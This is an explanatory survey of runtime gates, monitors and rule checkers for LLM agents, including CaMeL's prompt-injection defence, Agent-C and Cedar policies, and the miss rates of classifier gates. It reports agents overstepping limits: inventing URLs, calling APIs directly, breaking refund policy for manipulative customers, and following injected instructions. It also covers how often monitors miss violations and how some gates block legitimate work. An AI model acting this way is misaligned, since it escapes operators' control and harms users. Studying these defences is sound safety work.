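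The agent made errors about the three questions because it judged the quality of the answers, although it was instructed only to confirm that three answers existed. In one case the authors had listed three earlier JAIR papers without explaining how their own work differed, and the agent marked the answer as incomplete. Michelson and colleagues count this as a mistake, but JAIR asks for that explanation on its submission page and warns that it will not consider papers whose authors have not clearly answered all three questions. At least some of the measured error therefore comes from a mismatch between the prompt and the journal's published rule, and checking each click more carefully would not remove it.

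The agent had made 757 decisions by 25 February 2026. Michelson and colleagues kept improving the system during the later decisions but give no accuracy figure for them. The researchers also have close ties to JAIR, the journal they tested it on. Minton conceived JAIR and was its first executive editor, according to the journal's own history, which also lists the three researchers' company, InferLink, among its supporters. They probably know the task unusually well, and another team might need longer to write a working program.

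### The comparison with Comet

Michelson and colleagues also tried Comet, Perplexity's commercial browser with a built-in agent. They did not want to run it on the live site with a privileged login, so they built a local copy containing five sample papers, including one with no PDF and one ready for review. They gave Comet a single prompt describing the job and ran it three times.

In one run Comet judged all five papers correctly. In another it got three right, because it could not load the PDFs properly and so missed the formatting faults. In the third it got stuck trying to open one PDF and never finished. During that run it made up web addresses six times, all of which led to error pages, and once tried to call the site's API directly. None of this did any damage, but with a privileged account, visiting an invented address that happened to work could have deleted or rejected something.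 LEASH judged all five papers correctly in each of its three runs.

The bad run proves that an agent with a broad goal can behave this way, but three runs are too few to estimate how often. One bad run in three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 per cent, and LEASH's three clean runs do not rule out a failure rate of 60 per cent. The comparison was also uneven, since LEASH had a program written for this site and Comet had one prompt. Michelson and colleagues offer the comparison as an illustration, not a benchmark. A better test of the method would run the same model through the same small steps many times, with the checks on and with them off.

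Other web agents besides Comet also invent addresses. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) tested small language models on 104 tasks on live websites. When their main model, GPT-5 nano, tried to go directly to an address, the page did not exist 32 per cent of the time. The agents also worked through a series of subgoals, and a language model checked whether each one had been achieved. Even with plans based on human experts' annotations, GPT-5 nano completed every subgoal in only 38.5 per cent of cases. There were about three subgoals per task, each larger than LEASH's steps, so the result does not directly test LEASH. But it suggests that dividing up a task will not by itself make an agent reliable.

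A different change did more to reduce invalid actions, such as those that referred to a button that wasn't there. The share of invalid actions was 34 per cent when the model had to describe each action in full, but 2 per cent when it chose from a numbered list of the actions available on the page. The list resembles the one a preemptive shield provides, except that it contains every possible action, including any harmful ones.

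### What the checks can guarantee

LEASH checks whether the agent has carried out a step, not whether its judgment is right. After the agent compares a paper with the template, for example, the second check only confirms that a copy of the PDF exists. The agent can therefore complete every step as planned and still misjudge the paper, though this does no damage if the person reading the spreadsheet catches the mistake. An agent could also judge every paper correctly and click something harmful on the way, so the 90 per cent figure, which is evidence about judgment, doesn't show whether the agent's clicks were safe.

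There is much less evidence for the clicks. Michelson and colleagues state in the abstract that the agent works "without harm", but acknowledge in the discussion that they could not measure the gain in safety. A single task may involve hundreds of interactions, and someone would have to check each one for harmful effects. It is also unclear how to score a needless menu click against a form submitted with wrong data. Their claim is therefore a guarantee only in the very loose sense that nobody reported any harm. They also go too far in writing that LEASH gives web agents guarantees previously available only in robotics and planning. LEASH has neither a model nor a proof, whereas the water tank's shield comes with a proof covering every event its model allows.

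The checks also rely on a language model, which can make the same mistake twice. If it mistakes the password box for the username box when typing, it may do so again when checking and conclude that the username is in the right place. Suppose a task takes 200 steps, the agent gets 2 per cent of them wrong, and the checks miss one error in ten. The chance that at least one error goes unnoticed is then about 33 per cent (1 − 0.998²⁰⁰). If the checks miss half the errors because they repeat the agent's mistakes, the chance rises to about 87 per cent, though most of those errors would be harmless.

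A separate checker may help. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of checking coding agents' work. On one benchmark, having a second model review the work in a fresh session raised the share of solved tasks by an average of 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points, depending on the design. Making agents recheck their own work before finishing raised it by 0.7 to 6.0 points. These gains are in the quality of finished code, so they are only indirect evidence that a checker would prevent harmful clicks.

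Ordinary code can do some checks without a model, such as comparing the browser's address with the intended one. Althoubi used similar code to inspect commands before an agent ran them. Two tests, which checked whether a command was well formed and whether the program it named existed, caught half of the invalid commands and blocked no valid ones. Adding a third test, which checked the options given to each program, raised the share caught to 95.8 per cent but wrongly blocked 10 per cent of valid commands. None of these tests can detect a valid action that is a bad idea, such as a mistaken click on "Reject".

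LEASH also has no prohibitions. Each small task specifies what the agent should do, and none involves rejecting a paper, but nothing in the program forbids it. The agent's account has permission to reject papers, so the model could reject one by picking the wrong button. Michelson and colleagues plan to add explicit constraints, which the checks before and after each action would enforce. If a language model decides whether an action breaks a constraint, however, the protection will still depend on that model reading the page correctly.

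A firmer solution, based on the principle of least privilege, is to give the agent an account that can read submissions but cannot decide on them. Where a website offers no such account, the harness could replace free clicking with a short list of functions. *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (Jiang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that websites or outside developers provide functions with defined inputs, outputs and conditions of use. A screening agent might get functions for listing new papers and downloading PDFs, but none for rejecting submissions. Somebody would have to write these functions and maintain them as the site changed, and LEASH's designers hoped to avoid that work by letting a model read the page.

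## Written rules checked before each tool call

LEASH has to work out which button is which on a web page, and a language model can get that wrong. Many office and customer-service agents call functions instead of clicking buttons. A call such as *get_order_details* has a name and labelled arguments, so an ordinary program can read it exactly and check it against written rules before the call runs.

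### What happens between proposal and action

A gate of this kind checks each proposed call before the harness runs it. It can also use the record of earlier calls and their results, and it may look up facts in a database, such as who placed an order. If the call breaks a rule, the harness doesn't run it, and the model gets an error message or has to propose something else.

Many companies instead put their rules in the prompt and rely on the model to follow them. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, tested this on τ-bench, a benchmark where an agent serves simulated customers of an online shop or an airline. In one task they added, a customer who paid by credit card demands a refund to her PayPal account. The prompt included the shop's rule that refunds can go only to the original payment method or an existing gift card, but Claude Sonnet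 4.5 tried to send the money to PayPal. The model followed the retail policy in 93 per cent of tasks with ordinary customers, but with manipulative ones it broke a rule in 13 of 17 tasks, and in 5 it did what the customer wanted.

A gate only helps with the calls it checks. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a harness called JevAct, which checks calls that change a record and messages that end the agent's attempt, and lets everything else through. If it flags a proposal to change a record twice in a row, the agent's next proposal goes ahead without a check. This stops the agent from getting stuck, but it also lets a flagged change through if the agent keeps proposing it, so JevAct works more like a reviewer than a gate. Its feedback does seem to help. On telephone-support tasks, all eight models tested became more reliable, and the share of tasks they solved in all three attempts rose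 by an average of 16.9 percentage points. Results on airline tasks were mixed. Feedback can be useful even if it covers only some actions, but a safety limit has to cover every route to harm. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organisations during misconfigured tests.

### Agent-C: rules about the order of actions

Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, enforces rules about sequences of calls, such as "identify the customer before looking up an order". A developer writes the rules in a small language. Its *Before* form requires one call to come before another, and its *After* form requires one call to follow another. Other forms restrict the arguments of a call or require a call to happen at some point. Rules can refer to the results of earlier calls and to facts in the shop's database.

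In one task, a customer named Sofia Li wants to return a digital camera and gives her order number. Suppose the model immediately proposes to look up the order. Agent-C then takes these steps:

1. It reads the name of the tool and the order number from the model's output.
2. It checks the database to see whether the order exists and who placed it.
3. It adds the proposed call to the record, which so far contains no other calls.
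4. It translates the record and the rule into a logical formula and passes this to a solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true.

In simplified form, for an order *o*, the rule is:

∀*t*: lookup(*o*) at *t* ⇒ ∃*t*′ < *t*: identify at *t*′, with result = owner(*o*)

In other words, the agent must identify a customer before it looks up an order, and that customer must own the order. Here the agent has identified nobody, and nothing it does later can change that. The solver finds no way to satisfy the formula, so Agent-C rejects the call.

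Agent-C then steers the model towards a call that complies. It rewinds the output to the start of the function name, penalises the failed choice and has the model try again. This can produce a different call because a language model assigns probabilities to many possible continuations. The model might then identify the customer first. When it proposes the lookup again, the record contains the identification, so the solver finds a solution and the call runs. If no attempt succeeds within a set limit, Agent-C records an error message instead of making a call.

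Rewinding requires access to the model's probabilities, which providers of commercial models do not fully reveal, so with those models Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again. On the small open model Qwen3-8B, both methods prevented every violation, but the agent completed 42.1 per cent of retail tasks with rewinding and 36.5 per cent without it.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if the record complies with the rules before a call, it still complies after any call that Agent-C lets through. The proof is short because the program releases a call only after the solver approves it. But "complies" means only that some continuation of the record would satisfy the rules. The water tank's shield was stricter, since it required the agent to be able to keep the rules whatever the environment did next.

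The difference matters for an *After* rule, such as one that requires the agent to close every file it opens, but not for a rule about what must come first. Agent-C would let the agent open any number of files, because the agent could still close them later. If the agent then tried to finish with a file open, Agent-C would mark the run as an error, but the file would stay open.

### Agent-C's results

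Kamath and colleagues ran 115 retail and 50 airline tasks with ordinary customers, three times for each model. With Agent-C, every model followed the rules in every task. Their "utility" measure is the same as safe success, because it counts a task only if the agent completed it without breaking the policy.

| Model | Tasks | Followed the rules without a gate (per cent) | Safe success without a gate (per cent) | Safe success with Agent-C (per cent) |
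|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Retail | 37.7 | 25.5 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | Airline | 35.3 | 17.3 | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 93.0 | 76.5 | 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0 | 42.0 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 91.9 | 71.0 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3 | 38.0 | 42.8 |

Qwen3-32B gained the most, probably because without a gate it broke rules in nearly two-thirds of tasks, and each of those tasks counted as a failure even if the customer got what they wanted. The two stronger models gained between 1.5 and 4.8 points. On 50 airline tasks, 1.5 points is less than one task. Other experiments have found that blocking can prevent an agent from completing many tasks, so these gains may depend on how Agent-C helps the model find an alternative.

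In the 17 retail and 17 airline tasks with manipulative customers, no agent using Agent-C broke an encoded rule or did what the customer wanted. On ordinary tasks, Agent-C increased Qwen3-32B's average time from 333 to 480 seconds.

Kamath and colleagues also compared two other guardrails. One of them, DynaGuard, uses a second language model to judge each action against the policy. With Qwen3-32B on retail tasks, agents using DynaGuard followed the rules only 77 per cent of the time. Their safe success fell to 9.6 per cent, well below that of the agent with no guardrail. The judge missed many violations and seems to have blocked many useful actions as well.

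AgentSpec, the other guardrail, also enforces written rules, as Agent-C does. It reached 84 per cent conformance and 37.4 per cent safe success on the same tasks. In one case it made sure that the agent had identified the customer but did not check whether the order was hers, and the agent opened somebody else's order. A fixed rule is limited by the facts that the gate can look up. On airline tasks, however, AgentSpec's safe success with Qwen3-32B was 38.7 per cent, slightly higher than Agent-C's.

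### What 100 per cent conformance leaves out

Agent-C refuses every call that breaks one of its rules, so a score of 100 per cent on those rules mainly confirms that the program works as designed. The agent may still have broken other parts of the policy. The retail policy, for example, forbids it to make up information or give subjective recommendations, but Agent-C checks only tool calls, not what the agent writes to the customer.

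The weakest check is the one for the customer's consent. The policy requires the agent to list the details and get an explicit yes before it cancels or changes an order. Kamath and colleagues added a tool called *action_confirmed*, which the agent calls to record that the customer has agreed. Agent-C then checks that this call came before the cancellation. But the agent decides whether the customer agreed. If it misreads a question as a yes, or never asks, it can still call the tool, and the cancellation counts as compliant.

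Agent-C also enforces the shop's policy even where the policy is weak. The policy accepts a name and postcode as proof of identity, so anyone who knows both can pass as the customer. The guarantee also assumes that nothing else changes the shop's database while Agent-C is running. If someone dispatched an order between the check and the call, the agent might cancel it after cancellation was no longer allowed.

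### Cedar: rules that a language model writes

Agent-C's developers wrote most of its rules by hand. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) instead had a language model write the rules for agents. Their pipeline takes an agent's prompt, tool definitions and relevant policy documents, and produces rules in Cedar, a language from Amazon Web Services for deciding who may do what in a computer system.

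A program first uses the tool definitions to list the actions and data that the rules may mention. Gemini 3 Pro then drafts the rules. Cedar's software checks the draft for syntax errors, references to anything not on the list, contradictions and rules that have no effect. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether the draft matches the original policy. Gemini 3 Pro revises the rules in response to both checks. Once the rules are in use, no language model takes part in deciding whether to allow a tool call, so an attacker cannot get an exception by persuading a model.

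Suppose an agent that handles medical records proposes to add a medication order to a patient's file. The harness turns the proposal into a request that lists the agent, the action and its arguments. The Cedar engine then checks the request against each rule. One rule prohibits changing a record without confirmation, so if the request doesn't include a confirmation, the engine blocks the order.

The harness also blocks the call if the engine fails. But one rule, *default_allow*, apparently permits any call that no rule prohibits, which is the approach Saltzer and Schroeder advised against.

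Cedar keeps no record of past calls, so a rule that requires an allergy check before a prescription works only if the harness includes the result of that check, or at least the fact that it took place, with each request. Mondl and colleagues plan to add rules about the order of actions, which Agent-C already has.

Mondl and colleagues tested their Cedar rules on MedAgentBench, a set of simulated tasks with electronic medical records. An earlier team had written an 88-rule safety policy for the benchmark with GPT-5.2's help and had coded 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs through the Cedar rules. In runs with the hand-coded rules in place, the agents had broken none of those 23, but the Cedar rules still blocked 167 of 300 ordinary runs and 42 of 49 runs with manipulative prompts. Mondl and colleagues take this as evidence that their rules cover more of the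 policy than the hand-coded ones do.

A high block rate might also be evidence that the rules are too strict. Across three set-ups, the agent tried to change a record in 259 runs of the ordinary tasks, and the Cedar rules blocked it in 253 of them, or 98 per cent. Mondl and colleagues present such figures as a strength, but many of these tasks presumably called for the change.

The two rules that blocked calls most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before a change. A working agent might do both after a refusal and then succeed, but the test used recordings, which can't show how an agent would respond. Mondl and colleagues set out to measure coverage and did not measure how many tasks an agent could complete under their rules, so nobody knows how many of the 253 were false blocks. They warn that developers may switch off protection if the rules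 are too narrow.

### CaMeL: a plan that untrusted data cannot change

An attacker can still misuse the calls that a policy allows. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. The model receives the user's request and the attacker's text together and has no reliable way to tell whose instructions to follow. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps the request and the attacker's text apart.

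Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

1. A "privileged" model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
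2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, starts to run the program. It fetches the email and tags it as untrusted.
3. A "quarantined" model reads the email and returns an address. This model has no tools, so the worst that hidden instructions can do is make it return the wrong address.
4. The interpreter tags the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the rule for sending email, which requires a trusted recipient. If the address is one that the user's policy already trusts, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter asks the user.

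Willison proposed the separation into two models in 2023. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that it was not enough, because an attacker could replace Bob's address with their own, and the assistant would still follow its plan but send the message to the attacker. The tags and the rule in the last step prevent this. The tags can also record who may read a piece of data, so a rule can stop the assistant from sending a confidential file to someone outside the company.

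*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to groups of agents and specifies what the design guarantees. Untrusted data may decide which branch of a plan the agent follows, but it cannot add a branch. For example, if the plan is to pay an invoice when it is overdue and file it otherwise, a forged date could lead the agent to propose the payment, which would then have to pass the rule for payments. The forged date could not lead the agent to delete the accounts, because the plan contains no such step.

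According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, with "comparable task performance". However, an agent built this way has less freedom in how it plans. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) notes that CaMeL's plans must use a reduced version of Python, in which the model cannot define its own functions.

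Users also have to write the rules and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he finds such policies hard to think through. If the rules are vague or incomplete, the assistant will keep asking for approval.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies further gaps. CaMeL trusts the user's own request, so text that a user pastes in from a stranger may contain an attack. An attacker can also manipulate the content of the output. For example, a false meeting time in an email could end up in a reminder sent to the right person. Information may also leak through side channels, such as how long a step takes.

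Another limitation is that CaMeL checks each call only when the agent is about to make it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that helps a security team and needs approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan has no approval step, CaMeL refuses the final call, but only after the agent has spent time and money on the whole analysis.

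Their extension checks the plan before the first call. It converts the plan into a diagram of all possible steps and looks for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it sends that path back to the model, which can then revise the plan. The method can also check that a plan eventually closes every ticket it opens, which is hard to express in CaMeL's own rules. Like the water tank's shield, the method works on a simplified model. For example, it allows for any number of passes through a loop, so it may reject some safe plans.

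### When the rule misstates the policy

A gate enforces the rule as written, which may differ from what the policy's author meant. Kamath and colleagues call their version of the refund rule a faithful translation of the shop's policy. Their rule accepts a refund to the original payment method or to any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card", but the policy requires an existing gift card. The rule would therefore let through a refund to a gift card that doesn't exist, though the shop's own software might reject it.

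Kamath and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the retail rules from the policy, giving it a worked example and a list of available database checks. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, these rules gave the same scores as the handwritten ones. The researchers conclude that language models can make formal rules accessible to non-experts.

Kamath and colleagues print one pair of rules that suggests more caution, although they describe both rules as correct. The handwritten rule lets the agent open a customer's profile only if it has identified that same customer. Claude's rule lets the agent open any profile once it has identified someone, so on its own it would let one customer see another's details. The test could easily miss this because its customers were honest and had no reason to ask for someone else's profile.

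*Think Before You Act* gives an example of how such errors arise. JevAct uses a language model to turn a telephone company's policy into a checklist of steps that the agent must try before it gives up on a problem. One step is to switch on roaming for customers who are travelling. The model turned this into a check that passed if roaming was on "or the user is not traveling", and the check also passed if nobody had asked about travel. JevAct's developers fixed this by instructing the model not to treat a condition as ruled out when nobody has discussed it. The checklist then included a step to ask the customer.

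There is little good evidence on how common these errors are. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, kept their meaning. Translating a whole planning problem may be harder than translating a rule about refunds, and Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very uncertain. They find that the translations usually have valid syntax, which makes the errors easy to miss. Cedar's software would have the same problem, since it can detect a contradiction but not a misunderstood rule. In Mondl and colleagues' pipeline, only another language model checks the meaning.

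It is also unclear how much of a policy these methods capture. The earlier team hand-coded 23 of the 88 medical rules. Mondl and colleagues say their pipeline covers substantially more but do not give a number. Their log lists 15 rules from the policy text that blocked at least one call, and another 14 from the earlier team's software, which Claude Opus 4.7 had transcribed into Cedar to make the comparison fair. There may be other rules that never blocked a call. The block rates partly reflect the 14 transcribed rules, so they do not measure how much of the policy the translation captured.

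Software can filter out some rules that are too strict. JevAct's compiler discards questions that flag more than 10 per cent of a tool's calls during development, and it discarded 17 airline questions. This reduces false blocks, but it may also remove a correct rule that the agent often breaks. No similar filter can find a rule that blocks too little. To find one, somebody has to try to break the policy, as Kamath and colleagues did with their manipulative customers. They report no such test of the rules that Claude wrote.

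## Email and payments: which rules can be guaranteed

A rule can state a policy exactly and still be one that no gate can enforce. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which rules a gate can guarantee and what it costs to enforce the others approximately. The paper is a preprint by a single researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, and it mostly applies older results from computer security and statistics to AI agents. Its running example is an assistant that sends email and transfers money for a user under three rules:

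- Never email personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
- Never transfer more than a set amount to any one recipient in a day.
- Send nothing after the user has revoked access.

Ordinary software can check the cap and the revocation with certainty. The personal-data rule is harder to check because it requires judging whether an email contains personal data.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

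Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that if a monitor can only observe a program's steps and stop the program before a violation, it can enforce only safety properties.

The argument rests on the monitor having only a record of the steps so far in this run, with no information about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances. If those steps break the rule, the monitor must stop the program at once, because the program may never take a later step that would put things right. The monitor must also reject a bad run at some definite step. Any rule that a monitor can enforce in this way is a safety property.

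Schneider gives the example of a customer who has paid for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else before providing the service, but it can't make the seller provide it, because the seller may stop working.

Some safety properties can't be enforced either. A rule that nobody may wait more than ten seconds for a file is a safety property, but stopping the program can't prevent a violation because time keeps passing. The three-day deadline for the office's paper has the same problem. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, therefore separates the actions that a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. The assistant's gate can only observe the user's decision to revoke access, but it can still enforce the revocation rule because it controls later emails.

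### Ray's theorem

The gate in Ray's paper refuses individual actions and lets the agent continue. It cannot undo an action that has taken effect. Ray calls a gate sound if it never lets a violation through, whatever the agent proposes. A gate is transparent if it never changes or delays the actions of an agent that follows the rule throughout. A gate that refuses everything is sound but not transparent, and one that allows everything is transparent but usually not sound.

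The theorem states that a gate can be both sound and transparent for a rule exactly when two conditions hold. The rule must be a safety property, and the gate's memory must be sufficient to determine whether the record so far is still acceptable. In symbols, for any rule *P* that permits at least one run:

*P* is enforceable ⇔ *P* is a safety property and Good(*P*) ∈ RA[𝒯; Π]

As in Alpern and Schneider's definition, *P* is the set of acceptable runs. Good(*P*) is the set of finite records that contain no violation. RA[𝒯; Π] is the collection of all sets of records that a certain kind of automaton can recognise. The automaton has a fixed number of states and registers, and can keep counters, such as one for each recipient. 𝒯 is the set of tests it may apply, such as comparing a total with a cap. Π is the set of yes-or-no facts it gets from elsewhere, such as whether a recipient is on the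 approved list. The theorem assumes these facts are correct.

One direction of the proof is simple. If such an automaton exists, the gate runs it alongside the agent and refuses any action that would put the automaton in a bad state. The gate then blocks every violation and never refuses an agent that complies.

For the other direction, suppose that some gate were sound and transparent for a rule that is not a safety property. Then some run breaks the rule even though, at every point, it could still be continued into an acceptable run. Before each action, the gate has the same information it would have in an acceptable run that starts with the same actions, including the next one. Transparency requires the gate to allow that action in the acceptable run, so the gate allows it here too. It therefore allows every action in a run that breaks the rule, which contradicts soundness. The memory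 condition follows because the gate itself can serve as the automaton. A record is in Good(*P*) if the gate would refuse nothing in it.

Ray also proves that letting the gate replace actions, as a post-posed shield does, doesn't make any more rules enforceable. Replacing a refused action can still reduce what is lost by the refusal, if the safe replacement does part of the job.

### The daily cap

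Let *s* be the amount the assistant has already transferred to a recipient today, *v* the proposed transfer and *c* the cap. The gate allows the transfer if *s* + *v* ≤ *c*. It keeps a separate total for each recipient and each day. With a cap of 1,000 dollars, a short sequence might go like this:

| Day | Recipient | Proposed (dollars) | Already sent that day (dollars) | Sum (dollars) | Decision |
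|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Plumber | 600 | 0 | 600 | Allow |
| Monday | Caterer | 700 | 0 | 700 | Allow |
| Monday | Plumber | 500 | 600 | 1,100 | Block |
| Monday | Plumber | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | Allow |
| Monday | Plumber | 1 | 1,000 | 1,001 | Block |
| Tuesday | Plumber | 500 | 0 | 500 | Allow |

The gate counts only transfers that took effect, so the plumber's total stays at 600 dollars after the first refusal, and the transfer of 400 dollars goes through. A malicious email may lead the assistant to propose a payment of 5,000 dollars, but the email does not affect how the gate adds up transfers.

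The guarantee holds only if every transfer passes through the gate, the assistant cannot alter the totals, and the date comes from a trusted clock. An assistant that supplied its own date could start a new day at any time. The rule also allows the assistant to send 1,000 dollars to each of fifty recipients in one day, so an overall daily limit would need another counter.

The revocation rule needs even less memory. The gate records whether the user has revoked access and refuses every email after that.

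A rule that can never block anything is usually a mistake, so it would be useful if software could find such rules before anyone relied on them. Ray proves that a program can always do this for rules like the cap and the revocation, although it may take a long time. But no program can do it in every case if the rule language has two counters that can go down as well as up, and rules can test whether a counter is zero. Such rules can imitate any computer program, so the check would have to determine whether an arbitrary program ever finishes, which Turing proved impossible. This is a reason to keep rule languages simple.

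### Payments that must be confirmed

If the user adds a fourth rule, that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation message to the recipient, no gate can enforce it.

When the assistant proposes a payment, the gate must allow or refuse it before any confirmation exists. If the gate refuses, it may be blocking an assistant that would have sent the confirmation, so it isn't transparent. If it allows the payment, the money is sent and the confirmation may never follow, so the gate isn't sound. The gate can't intervene later either, because the rule is a liveness property and has no definite moment of violation.

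A more powerful mechanism, called an edit automaton, can hold back an action and release it later. According to *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018), edit automata can enforce some liveness properties as well as safety properties. An edit automaton could hold each payment until the assistant proposes the confirmation, then release both. This works only if the payment can wait and the confirmation doesn't depend on its result. A confirmation that has to quote the bank's transaction number, for example, can't be written until the payment has gone through.

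The user could instead choose a similar rule that a gate can enforce, such as "Make no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed." This is a safety property, and it leaves at most one payment unconfirmed at any time. Alternatively, ordinary software could send a confirmation after each payment, so that following the rule would no longer depend on the assistant.

### Personal data and the error trade-off

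Part of the personal-data rule is easy to check. The gate can look up each recipient in the approved list and let email to approved recipients through. It needs a judgment about the content only when the recipient is not on the list.

The user could avoid even that judgment by forbidding all email to unapproved recipients. Schneider notes that a monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the looser one, but may block harmless behaviour. A user who never writes to strangers might accept the stricter rule, but a salesperson could not, because it would block email to new customers.

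Otherwise, a judge, typically a language model, has to score each email for how likely it is to break the rule. The gate blocks emails that score at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets fewer violations through but blocks more emails that follow the rule.

Ray checks the paper's formulas on an artificial judge with scores that follow two bell curves. Harmless actions have an average score of 0 and violations an average of 2.5, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The error rates at different thresholds follow from these assumptions:

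| Threshold | Harmless actions blocked (per cent) | Violations missed (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.6 | 50.0 |
| 2.0 | 2.3 | 30.9 |
| 1.25 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 2.3 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 0.6 |
| Block everything | 100 | 0 |

Plotting these pairs of error rates gives the error trade-off curve, which statisticians call an ROC curve. A theorem that Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 implies that, for this judge, no rule based on the same score can get below the curve. As with the purchasing agent, reducing both kinds of error requires better information, such as the user's original request. That request may show, for example, that the user asked the assistant to send a passport number to a hotel.

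Coding agents face the same trade-off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which a language model reviews the agent's riskier actions. A fast first check blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Adding a slower review of the actions that the first check flagged cut false blocks to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent. Anthropic tested on only 52 real violations, so the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent.

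A human judge may do worse than an automated one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts. The testers rejected 13.6 per cent of these commands, while the automated gate blocked 89 per cent. The testers were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result.

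### What a statistical certificate promises

Blocking every action meets any limit on missed violations, so a useful threshold must also let harmless actions through. A method called conformal risk control finds such a threshold without assuming anything about the shape of the score curves.

Suppose the user wants the gate to miss at most 10 per cent of forbidden emails. She collects 39 forbidden emails, has the judge score them and sets the threshold at the fourth-lowest score. If no scores are tied, three of the 39 fall below the threshold.

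Now the assistant proposes another forbidden email. If it is the same kind of email as the other 39, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 40. The gate misses the email only if its score is among the four lowest, which has a probability of 4/40, or 10 per cent. In general, if *m* of *n* examples fall below the threshold, (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 1) must be no greater than the target. *CARE* (2026) uses the same formula to limit errors in medical summaries.

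The added 1 matters when examples are scarce. With ten examples, the fraction is at least 1/11, or about 9 per cent, even if the gate catches all of them, so a 5 per cent target forces the gate to block everything. The user needs at least 19 examples for a 5 per cent target and 99 for a 1 per cent target. Even then, the threshold may be so low that the gate blocks most harmless emails, since the method doesn't limit false blocks.

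The guarantee is also an average, taken over the choice of examples as well as over new cases, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. A user who happens to collect 39 unusually obvious violations may get a threshold that misses 20 per cent of later ones. The guarantee still holds, because other users with other samples would miss fewer than 10 per cent.

The main assumption is that the examples and the later violations are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same mixture of cases. Anthropic's figures show how much the mixture can matter. Its gate missed 17 per cent of real unauthorised actions in earlier tests, but in later ones it missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands shown to testers and 7 per cent of synthetic attacks. Improvements in the gate may explain some of the difference, but Anthropic warns that the 7 per cent figure is not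 the miss rate on real traffic. Attackers make the assumption even less safe, because they look for cases the judge gets wrong.

### How small errors add up

Small error rates add up over a long task, as they did for the web agent's checks. If the gate misses each violation with probability *β* and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of *H* violations gets through is

1 − (1 − *β*)*ᴴ*

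With a 2 per cent miss rate, the chance that at least one of 20 forbidden attempts gets through is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. Similarly, a gate that blocks 3 per cent of harmless actions interrupts about 46 per cent of harmless 20-step tasks (1 − 0.97²⁰). A judge with these error rates would still be far better than the artificial one in the table.

The 33 per cent figure applies to an assistant that tries something forbidden at every step, perhaps because an attacker has taken control of it. If each action has only a 1 per cent chance of being forbidden, the risk over 20 steps falls to about 0.4 per cent.

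The misses may also not be independent, since a judge that doesn't recognise a customer number as personal data will probably miss it every time. In the extreme case, where the judge either catches all 20 attempts or misses all 20, the chance that anything gets through is only 2 per cent, but if one email goes out, all 20 do.

Ray's certificate for whole tasks adds up the risks of the individual steps, so it does not have to assume independence. To keep the risk below 5 per cent over 20 steps, the gate may miss at most 0.25 per cent of violations at each step. By the formula above, the user would need at least 399 examples of forbidden emails to certify this, more than most offices are likely to have. She could instead calibrate the threshold on whole tasks, which needs only 19 tasks for a 5 per cent target, but the recorded tasks would have to resemble future tasks in full, including how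 many violations each contains.

When Anthropic's gate blocks an action, it returns the refusal to the agent, which can try something safer. It involves a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. A false block therefore usually leads to one extra attempt rather than a failed task. But allowing retries makes the gate's overall effect harder to predict, because it depends on what the agent tries next.

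### When blocking changes the agent's behaviour

Ray proves that recording an agent without a gate and counting the actions the gate would have blocked can give the wrong estimate of the gate's performance, even with unlimited recordings.

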